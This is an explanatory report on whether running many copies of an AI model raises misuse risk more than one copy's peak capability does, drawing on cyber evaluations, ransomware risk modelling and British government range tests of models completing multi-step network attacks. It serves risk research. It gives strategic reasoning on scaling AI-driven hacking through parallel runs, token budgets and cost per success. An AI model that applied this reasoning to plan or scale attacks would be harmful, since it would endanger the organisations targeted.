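# Does running many copies of an AI model change the risk of misuse, compared with how capable one copy is?

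## How numbers and skill combine in an attack

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network, defrauding people, spreading propaganda or helping make a biological weapon. The danger from misuse depends partly on the model's peak capability, meaning the hardest task that one copy can complete under good conditions. It also depends on deployment scale, meaning how many copies run, how many attempts they make and how many people have access. Safety tests mostly measure peak capability. An attacker can gain from either, and it is unclear how far one can make up for a lack of the other.

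Much of the evidence comes from hacking, which has its own vocabulary. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to attack. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. The AI systems that hunt for vulnerabilities are usually agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps with little or no human direction. A scaffold is the software around an agent that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results. A copy, or instance, is one running session of a model. A run is one try by one copy at a task, and it ends when the copy succeeds, fails or uses up its budget.

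### From one trained model to many copies

A developer trains a model once, producing a large file of numbers. Anyone with that file and suitable chips can run as many copies of the model as the chips allow, whereas a criminal group that wants a second expert hacker has to find or train one. The research group Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that training a leading model commonly takes tens of thousands of chips, while running one instance takes only a few dozen. Each set of chips can also serve many sessions at once. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a new model could run "millions" of copies, though the number falls a hundredfold if each copy uses a hundred times as much computing.

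Epoch AI proposed an economic formula in which output is proportional to I × T^c, where T is the computing used to train a model and I is the computing used to run it. The exponent c is probably near 1, though this is quite uncertain. Doubling I runs twice as many copies and doubles the output, while raising T makes each copy better. If c is exactly 1, a model trained with a tenth of the computing can match the better model's output by using ten times as much computing to run. Epoch AI had in mind products such as lines of code, and it warned that this trade-off usually works only across a few orders of magnitude.

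If the formula applied to attacks, harm would be the product of skill and the number of copies. This holds only if each extra copy contributes as much as the last and the task is one where more copies can make up for less skill. Attacks often don't meet at least one of these conditions.

### Three meanings of "many"

A warning about "many copies" can refer to one attacker running many copies, many attackers who each have access, or many attempts on one target, and the consequences differ. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of breaking into a company. An attacker who sends 1,000 copies against 1,000 companies can expect about ten break-ins. If 1,000 people each run one copy against a company they choose, the expected total is still about ten, but the police have no single operation to find and shut down, and the choice of victims depends on a thousand people's motives. If all 1,000 runs target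 one company, it will almost certainly be breached, provided the runs are independent, which is a big assumption. The other 999 companies are not attacked.

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected AI to expand the set of actors who can carry out an attack, the rate at which they can do it and the set of targets worth attacking. They called a system "scalable" if more computing power or more copies would let it complete many more instances of a task it can already do. This definition leaves open what copies add on a task the system cannot do. Their main example was deceptive email. A message tailored to its victim works better than a generic one but takes skilled labour, so attackers have had to choose between quality and quantity. Brundage and colleagues thought AI would ease this trade-off.

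### The case for counting copies

Many organisations are safe from expert hackers largely because such hackers are few. *Offense at Scale* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, calls this assumption "attacker scarcity". It gives the example of a software firm with 50 employees. The firm faces little risk of an expert, targeted break-in because people who could do it have more valuable targets, not because of its defences. Large firms rely on the same scarcity when they plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

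Irregular argues that AI can end the scarcity of specialist skill without automating a whole attack. An intrusion is a series of steps, and attackers have tended to get stuck on the few that need a specialist, such as developing an exploit. Once a model speeds those up, a human can direct the rest and move on sooner to the next victim. The question then "shifts from capability to volume". Defenders have the same models, but they must protect every part of a system because an attacker can choose the weakest.

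This argument still depends on capability. Irregular's evidence is a test called Spell Bound, in which a model has to find the flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme and use it to forge signatures. Until recently, tasks of that kind separated leading models from real experts. The number of copies began to matter because models were beginning to solve them. Irregular has test results for the skill, but it inferred its claim about volume from costs, without counting actual attacks.

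Thomas Ptacek, who worked for 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, came to much the same view in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). Ptacek writes that experts study web browsers because reliable browser exploits are the most valuable. They neglect the routers, printers and databases in every regional bank and hospital chain, and "a scarcity of elite attention" has protected those systems as much as good engineering has. Ptacek expects attackers to target everything instead of choosing. None of the veteran researchers Ptacek consulted disputed the direction of the forecast, but two had reservations. One thought that layered defences would keep exploits difficult even once vulnerabilities were easy to find. The other expected agents to succeed with variations on documented techniques, but pointed out that a lot of technique is undocumented.

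In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan forecast that a state or criminal group will soon be limited by "their token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ". (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so their number is a measure of computing used.) Heelan attached two conditions. The model must be capable enough to make sensible decisions that move the search forward, and it needs a verifier, an automatic test of whether a run has succeeded. Exploits are well suited to automatic testing. One of Heelan's tests counted an exploit as successful if it produced a network connection that the attacked program could never make in normal use.

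These arguments mostly concern one attacker with many copies. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026), was more concerned with how many people have access. Schneier argues that skill and ability used to be the same thing, and that computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Even if they were exaggerating, they had learned how systems work. The "script kiddies" of the same era ran other people's tools with little understanding of them. AI widens the gap again. Schneier's concern is partly moral. He argues that the years spent training as a doctor or an engineer also instil a code of conduct, which is why murderous doctors are rare, and that a person who gets the ability from a model skips those years.

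An anonymous reader of Schneier's blog replied that the number of script kiddies does not matter, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. The reader conceded that if one gets in, the rest may too. This is a fair point about a well-maintained network facing many attackers with identical tools. It applies less to a 50-person firm whose defences no expert has ever tested.

### Copies that fail together

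The number of copies can overstate what an attacker gains, because the thousandth copy may do exactly what the first one did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as "low variance". Two copies of a model differ only in their input text and scaffold, and where those match, their behaviour tends to match too. When 30 agents started at the same moment on a project to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If 18 copies in an attack made the same wrong guess about where a vulnerability lies, the attacker would learn only what one copy would have shown. This is called correlated failure, and it happens because the copies share the same weaknesses. Anthropic does expect more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and different makers.

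*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often three copies of one model were all wrong together when observing the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. If each copy erred one time in ten and their errors were independent, all three would err together one time in a thousand. Copies of Claude models were all wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as this kind of calculation predicts, and copies of GPT-5.4-mini 3.5 times as often. Reading a teammate in a card game is very different from hacking, so the exact multiples probably do not apply to hacking.

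Mixing models helps less than one might hope because different models can share errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested the old idea in software reliability that programs written separately should fail on different inputs. In 81 of the 146 pairs that allowed a comparison, two AI-written programs in different programming languages failed on exactly the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate.

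Successes also overlap. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, complained of duplicate reports on its security mailing list, caused by "different people finding the same things with the same tools", as TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reported. According to heise online's *Linus Torvalds*, he added that a vulnerability one person finds with an AI tool is by definition no secret, because someone else can find it too. A hundred groups of attackers with the same model may discover little more than one group would, but each group then has the exploit and can use it on different victims until the vulnerability is fixed.

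Copies that work together also interfere with each other. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each copy worked on a different one and progress was fast. Compiling the Linux kernel, however, was a single large task. All 16 copies hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the extra 15 added nothing. Carlini changed the scaffold so that an existing compiler handled most of the kernel's files and each copy worked on a different set of the remaining ones, which split the task into many again. Dividing the work differently did not overcome some other limits. The copies never produced one component within the size Linux allows, and earlier models in the same series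 could barely produce a working compiler.

In Anthropic's later experiments, 10 to 80 agents worked on a shared program, and the share of their proposed changes that was accepted fell as the group grew. The fall was steep for older models, but most of the newer ones avoided it by rarely editing each other's files. In another test, agents competing for a system with limited capacity flooded it with job requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

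Extra copies help more in searching for vulnerabilities, because one copy's miss does not spoil another's work. Anthropic gave 45 copies of its Claude Mythos Preview model a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search, and compared them with copies working separately on assigned sections of code. The group found 266 vulnerabilities and the separate copies found 21, but the group also used four times as many tokens and could search anywhere. Within the same core code, the cost per vulnerability was about equal. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because they had only 12 finds in common, though that is more than half of the 21 that the separate copies found.

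### The arithmetic of repeated runs

A short calculation makes it clearer when correlation of this kind matters. Let p be the chance that one run succeeds against a target and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 100 runs and 95% with 300. When the number of runs times the chance per run is small, the chance of at least one success is close to that product, so doubling the number of runs helps about as much as doubling the chance per run. In that range, an attacker can make up for a less capable model by running more copies.

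Now suppose that the average is still 1% per run, but there are two kinds of target. Each run has a 2% chance of succeeding against half of the targets and no chance against the other half.

| Runs per target | Every target at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 300 | 95% | 49.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

A hundred runs per target now succeed on 43% of targets, and no number of runs takes the figure past 50%, because repetition only helps on targets where a single run has some chance of success. Only a more capable model, or a different one, can change that limit. A tester could easily miss it, since the table shows almost the same results for the two cases after ten runs per target. The limit doesn't matter to an attacker who makes a single run at each of many targets, because the expected number of victims is then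 just the number of targets multiplied by the average chance of success.

Real collections of tasks seldom split so neatly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed the case where the chance of success on a single run varies continuously across tasks, down towards zero. On any one task, the probability that every run fails shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, as the formula implies. The average over all tasks improves far more slowly if enough of them have tiny chances of success. For example, when the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after n runs is 1/(n + 1), so an attacker needs roughly ten times as many runs to cut the failure rate to a tenth.

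*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for repair rather than attack. It set 250 tasks in which an agent had to find and fix vulnerabilities in real software, with four attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of single attempts. Four attempts would have solved 98% of the tasks if every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, but they solved only 72.8%. Astra passed 138 tasks on all four attempts, 44 on some and 68 on none. A few of the 68 may be refusals, since an attempt counted as a failure if a safety filter blocked it. Switching to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of those 68 tasks, though Opus failed every attempt at 17 tasks that Astra had solved.

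On the same benchmark, four attempts by a weaker model beat one attempt by the best agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 73.6% of tasks within four attempts, at four cents an attempt, while Opus 5.5 solved 67.1% in one attempt at $1.85. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of repetition, because it counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts passes the benchmark's tests, and a real defender may have no such tests for picking out the good repair. An attacker can usually tell which attempt succeeded, because the exploit works. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call success in attack "self-certifying" for this reason.

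A few runs are not enough to distinguish a small chance of success from zero. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested a small coding model on 128 tasks, and the model failed 83 of them in all eight runs. Eight further runs with modified versions of the agent solved seven of the 83, leaving 76 unsolved. The paper cautions that "never" describes only the runs made, since a task with a 10% chance of success stays unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. Such a task would stay unsolved in all sixteen runs only 19% of the time, so most of the 76 probably have chances well below 10%. Some could still have a 1% chance, and an attacker who made 300 runs at one of those would probably succeed at least once.

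An older experiment shows the same uncertainty in a real search for vulnerabilities. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan (2025) gave several models 100 runs each at finding a known flaw in the Linux kernel. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. By the formula, a 95% chance of finding the flaw takes 36 runs at o3's rate and 99 at Sonnet 3.7's. The number for Sonnet 3.5 is unknown, because a model with a true 3% chance per run would still find nothing in 100 runs about one time in twenty. When Heelan supplied nearly four times as much code, o3's rate dropped to 1 in 100, but its other reports included a similar vulnerability that Heelan had not known about. Finding it meant reading through roughly 50 false alarms for every real flaw, and without a verifier, that work grows with the number of runs.

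The formula assumes that a failed run uses up only computing time. That is true when the attacker is searching source code or developing an exploit on their own machine. It is much less true inside a live network, where one wrong action can expose the intruder and end the whole operation, as Heelan pointed out in 2026. If defenders remove the attacker after the third of 100 planned runs, the attacker cannot carry out the remaining 97.

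## A risk model that separates the number of attacks from their quality

The arithmetic above needs two numbers that criminals do not publish: how many attacks they make and how often they succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated both, and then estimated how AI changes them. Many of the team work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their risk model treats the expected yearly damage from one type of attack as the product of four factors:

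yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

An actor is a person, a gang or a state unit. An attempt here is one actor's attack on one victim, however many copies of an AI model take part. Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of attacks, which Murray and colleagues call volume. The chance of success measures an attack's quality, or efficacy.

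The model covers nine scenarios with increasingly capable attackers. An amateur sends deceptive emails (phishing) and diverts an invoice payment. One to three people steal data using bought passwords, or steal passwords to sell. Gangs of about ten professionals flood a company's website with traffic, or attack a small or large firm with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. State-level hackers sabotage a small or large electricity company, and a leading state's top unit steals weapons designs.

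### From test scores to damage

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers gain nothing from AI, using figures from police, governments and the security industry. They split each attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 stages, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. Every step in a scenario has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the chance of the first step times the chance of the second if the first succeeds, and so on.

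They estimated what AI adds using two sets of test problems. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. "Current AI" meant the best scores they could find in autumn 2025, which were 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench and 12.5% for OpenAI's o3 on BountyBench. "Saturation" meant that an AI model reliably solves every problem in both sets.

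The risk model had to simplify o3's BountyBench results to convert them into a level of skill. o3 had found five vulnerabilities, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47 from easiest to hardest. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest add up to 105, and including the fifteenth would bring the total above 113, so the risk model treats o3 as able to find exactly the 14 easiest. o3 had missed 12 of those and found three much harder ones.

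Nine human specialists then answered questions about one scenario, ransomware against small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between. One question was how likely a gang would be to get into a small firm's network if the gang's AI model could solve problems up to a given difficulty. Murray and colleagues also put the questions for all nine scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in five roles, such as malware analyst and network defender. In the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), an older Claude model wrote role descriptions of this kind.

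Each answer included a best guess and a range. A simulation picked a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplied the values together. Repeating this 100,000 times gave a spread of possible yearly damage.

### Ransomware against small firms

The scenario that both humans and Claude assessed involves a ten-person gang that gets into a firm of 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched program, copies its data and encrypts its files. Without AI, the most likely number of such gangs is about ten. Murray and colleagues estimated this roughly, starting from an assumed 700 or so groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers, of which about 200 are ten-person gangs. They kept the 40% of those gangs that attack firms of this size, then the 40% of the remainder that both steal and encrypt data, then the 29% of those that get in through a vulnerability.

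The number of attempts was harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues got 150 a year from the gang's working hours, 350 from its past successes, and 400 from its need for roughly one payout a month, and they settled on 200. Each attempt has nine steps, and multiplying their chances of success, which range from 50% to 90%, gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attempt succeeds. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than the ransom. Multiplying the four factors gives $102 million in damage a year.

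The table compares that baseline to the results with AI. The AI columns use Claude's answers and give the most likely value from the simulation.

| | No AI | Current AI (autumn 2025) | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Yearly damage | $102m | $103m | $196m |
| 5th to 95th percentile of damage | – | $8.8m to $1.75bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

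The columns are not comparable, so the lower chance of success shown with AI doesn't mean that AI makes attacks less likely to succeed. The first column multiplies best guesses together. In a simulation that multiplies many uncertain numbers, most results are low and a few are very high, so the most common result can be far below the product of the best guesses.

A fairer comparison multiplies the most likely values in all three cases. Claude's answers raised the estimated chance of success at all five technical steps it assessed. For example, the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines rose from 50% to 61% with current AI. Together, these changes raise an attack's overall chance of success from 6.4% to about 10% with current AI and about 13% at saturation. The number of attacks per year rises from 2,000 to about 2,600 with current AI and 4,400 at saturation.

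By this rough estimate, current AI multiplies the number of attacks by 1.3 and their chance of success by 1.6. At saturation, these multipliers are nearly equal, at 2.2 and 2.1, while damage per successful attack rises by less than a fifth. Most of the extra attacks come from new gangs. At saturation, there are 77% more gangs, and each makes 25% more attempts.

### Results across the nine scenarios

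Current AI raised the average estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. It lowered the estimate for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would hinder attackers this skilled. Murray and colleagues also suspect a fault in the method, because Claude often gave a narrower, more symmetric range than the lopsided baseline range, which lowers the average even if AI has no effect.

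To measure how much each factor contributed to a rise in risk, the paper compared the logarithm of each factor's change. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so doubling the number of attacks counts as much as doubling their chance of success. None of the four factors dominated. In most scenarios, current AI increased both the number of attacks and their chance of success, but in the theft of data with bought passwords, it increased the number of attacks but not their chance of success.

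Attempts per actor were not the largest cause of change in any scenario. Claude's answers cited the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure. Among the human specialists, who considered only ransomware attacks on small firms, some pointed out that AI could drastically shorten the slowest technical work, while others doubted that a gang would want to attract attention with so many more attacks. They also doubted that a lack of skill keeps new gangs out, since the ransomware group LockBit had asked would-be partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

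AI increased the number of ransomware gangs targeting small firms but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. This fits Irregular's argument that a shortage of skilled attackers has been protecting small firms.

These results support the view that AI increases both the number and the quality of attacks, but they provide little evidence about the effect of running more copies. The risk model's only input about AI is the hardest problem an AI model can solve, which is a measure of peak capability. The extra attacks are those that experts expect a more capable AI model to cause. If a gang ran ten times as many copies of the same AI model, none of the risk model's inputs would change.

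The multiplication also means that doubling the attacks always doubles the damage, which answers part of the question by assumption. That assumption is reasonable when each attack has a new victim, but not when a gang keeps attacking the same one.

### How far to trust the estimates

Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human specialists' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs and attempts, were up to 70% lower. The humans sometimes expected an increase in total damage more than ten times as large as Claude did. The finding that attempts per actor never matter most therefore depends on Claude's estimates of a kind of quantity for which it gave lower answers than the humans. The humans also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable.

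Another weakness is that the four factors probably influence each other, while the risk model links them only through the test scores and each expert's general outlook. Responding to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a summary that the team posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader named Fabien argued that attacks could rise sharply once a method proves profitable, and that defenders would spend more once their losses mounted. Fabien thought it would be better to ask experts to estimate the total damage directly, so that they could allow for such reactions.

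The team conceded that assuming independence is limiting, and that the risk model's biggest drawback is probably that it is static. They defended asking narrow questions, arguing that experts interpret them more consistently and that a single total would not show where the damage comes from. Fabien's argument is stronger on the size of the damage. But a single total would not help separate the number of attacks from their quality, and the two are harder to separate anyway if better attacks attract more attackers.

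Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, because the method is new and the use of simulated experts is still experimental. Even in the ransomware scenario, the top of the range for current AI is about 200 times the bottom. They also left out defenders' responses and assumed that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. They think the results can still help with comparisons, such as when deciding which risks to tackle first.

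Their case for publishing rough numbers rests on an example from nuclear power. The US regulator's 1975 study of reactor risk traced most of the danger to seemingly minor events. The regulator later rejected part of the study, but the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with events of that kind.

Cybench, one of the two tests, can also no longer measure further progress. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's Mythos was the first AI model to complete every Cybench task, so an existing model already meets one of the two conditions for "saturation". The team told Fabien that relying on only two benchmarks was probably their main limitation, and that they were adding other evidence, such as tests on simulated networks and records of real incidents.

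### Judging risk without a formula

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, February 2025) argued that capability tests alone are a poor guide to danger. (Swanda later worked on the nine scenarios too.) A high score makes attackers more likely to use an AI model, but they also care whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, is easy to use and gets past defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets less skilled people join in. Scale matters here in two ways, because one attacker can reach more victims and more people can become attackers.

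To test the approach on chat assistants, they wrote 100 technical questions that a hacker might ask in the middle of an attack, worded so that their purpose was not obvious. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered at least 90% of them, and 33% to 55% of the answers were correct.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate despite those scores. An assistant that answers one question at a time speeds up someone who already knows the work, but it does not save them much money or help them reach many more victims, and it cannot get a beginner through a whole attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda were rating the chat assistants of 2024. They expected considerably more risk from freely available tools that automate the later stages of a ransomware attack, because these would save labour and let one group run many attacks.

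Their other example is phishing, for which Murray and colleagues later estimated the largest rise. AI models could write convincing emails by 2023, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing that year. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing emails was probably not what limited the number of attacks, though they acknowledged that criminals might be slow to adopt AI. If they are right, a large improvement in one step of an attack can add very little while something else the attack needs is still scarce.

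They also discuss the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which capabilities criminals will take up. They accept that any list of risk factors will be incomplete, but answer that researchers cannot study everything and need some way to choose. Their method involves more judgement than the four-factor product and gives no figure to check.

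By September 2026 the field still had no agreed way to do better. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art. Several of its authors had also worked on the nine scenarios. The open questions it lists include how to validate a risk model and keep it up to date. Records of real attacks would help, and Anthropic has sorted the activity of 832 banned accounts into the same ATT&CK catalogue. Such records can show which steps attackers use AI for, but they are much less informative about how many attacks failed, the number Murray and colleagues found hardest to get.

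## British government tests of how results change with computing spent

Murray and colleagues' risk model has no input for computing power, so it cannot show what an attacker gains by using more of it with the same AI model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has measured part of that gain by testing how far a model gets with different token budgets. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write in one run. A larger budget costs money, as extra copies do, but it allows a longer run rather than more runs.

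### Two simulated networks

AISI's longest tests take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts built with vulnerabilities. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to copy sensitive data out of a protected database. Along the way, it has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and take programs apart to see how they work. The other range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

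Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the attack scenario The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). With 100 million tokens, models completed up to 59% more steps, and the person running them needed no special skill to get the improvement. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no plateau.

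Better models therefore raised the number of steps completed almost sixfold in eighteen months, from 1.7 to 9.8, while ten times the computing raised it by at most 59%. An attacker with only GPT-4o could not have closed that gap by buying more computing. If each tenfold increase in tokens had added one step (59% of GPT-4o's 1.7), the model would have needed eight such increases, or a hundred million times the tokens, to reach 9.8 steps.

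Extra computing can make up much more of the gap between models released close together. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model two months newer, completed 22. Opus 4.6 had gained about six steps from its last tenfold increase in tokens, so another, to a billion, would bring its average level with Mythos's if the trend held. It might still not finish the attack, which Mythos did in 3 of its 10 runs and no earlier model had done.

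Step counts also make partial progress look better than it is. The best run in the March study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, because the later steps take longer. In an April post, AISI estimated 20 hours for the whole attack without explaining the change, and it repeated the higher figure in later posts. The revision does not affect the step counts or success rates, but it makes any claim about how many hours of human work a model did on this range uncertain by almost half.

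On Cooling Tower, the newest models in the March study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of the network, not the industrial ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos, which AISI had by May, completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Anthropic had improved the model without changing its name, so results published under the same name a month apart can reflect different levels of capability.

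### What a longer run costs

AISI also has a large set of shorter hacking tasks, which separately test skills such as breaking ciphers or attacking websites. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and Irregular each gave models much larger token budgets than usual on such tasks. Until late 2025, extra tokens had rarely changed the results, because models lost track of what they had done and could not recover from mistakes. Models released in November 2025 could use 10 to 50 times the typical budget productively. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

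These long runs were cheap. AISI's averaged about $10 and always cost less than $60, while Irregular's cost from under $1 to nearly $100, depending on the difficulty. But each doubling of the budget raised AISI's success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the one before. Some commentators have compared this to "proof of work", a contest that the bigger spender wins.

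Irregular proposed judging whether extra spending is worthwhile by the cost per success, which is the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost every run stops before it can succeed, so the attacker pays for many failures and few successes. A larger budget lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Past some point it rises again, because in most of the runs still going, the model has made a fatal error, followed a useless lead or met a problem it cannot solve. AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise in their results for difficult tasks.

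Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) give an example of the rising part in *Beyond Success Rate*. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on the hacking puzzles of Cybench, one of the two test sets that Murray and colleagues used. With a limit of $0.80 per puzzle, the model solved 76.1% at $1.03 per success. With a limit of $2.10, it solved 86.4% at $1.45 per success. Each additional puzzle solved under the higher limit cost about $4.60, well above the average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a better model, solved 94.1% under the higher limit at a lower cost of $1.16 per success.

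A larger token budget can raise a model's success rate while also raising the number of tokens used per success. A defender may care about the success rate however many tokens are used, but a criminal with many possible victims will care about tokens per success. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. It uses this example to warn that a test with a small budget could miss that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. The example also implies that, if runs use their whole budget, short runs would use an average of 40 million tokens per success and long runs 167 million. An attacker with 50 million tokens could make 25 short runs at one target. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success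 would be 72%, compared with 30% for a single long run.

The 5% is an average over many tasks, and that calculation would be a strong argument for many copies only if it described a single task. If the 5% comes from a few easy tasks that the model nearly always solves, 25 short runs add almost nothing. AISI's models solved 8% of tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, which suggests that some tasks need a long run.

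### One long run or ten short ones

Extra computing can go into one long run (serial use) or several separate runs (parallel use). Serial use gives the model time to explore, detect its mistakes and continue from where it is. In parallel use, every copy starts from the beginning, and one of them may make better choices. Most of AISI's results on token budgets concern serial use, so they do not by themselves show that running more copies helps.

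McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, compared the two approaches directly in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They took a fixed number of tokens per task and either gave all of it to one run or split it equally among ten, counting the task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. The table gives averages over six models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

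| Test | Tokens per task | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
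| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Ten short runs helped greatly with questions that a model answers without tools. They helped much less on the other three tests, where the model has to act, look at the result and act again. On those tests, they helped only when the total token budget was near its maximum, because a tenth of a smaller budget was too little for a run to make progress. The comparison overstates the benefit of parallel runs on the medical questions, because a user often can't recognise the right answer among ten.

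Newer models tended to benefit less from splitting the tokens across ten runs. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This pattern is suggestive at most, because the correlations rest on six models and the FrontierMath results on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues did not include hacking in this comparison, and their ten runs did not share findings or divide the work.

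The same trade-off is clearer in The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that no model had completed the attack on a budget under 30 million tokens. An attacker who splits 100 million tokens evenly among ten copies, each attempting the whole attack alone, should therefore expect all ten to fail. The first version of Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs with a budget of 100 million tokens per run.

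AISI found that the tokens an agent needs for a task rise with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person a minute took agents thousands of tokens, an hour's task took millions, and a week's work took billions. The trend held even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. The tokens needed were proportional to human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. By that rule, a 20-hour attack needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, or 6 to 14 times as many if the attack would actually take 14 hours. Individual tasks varied a lot around the trend, but it explains why copies that each have a small token limit all fail on long attacks.

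### Why better models gain more from computing

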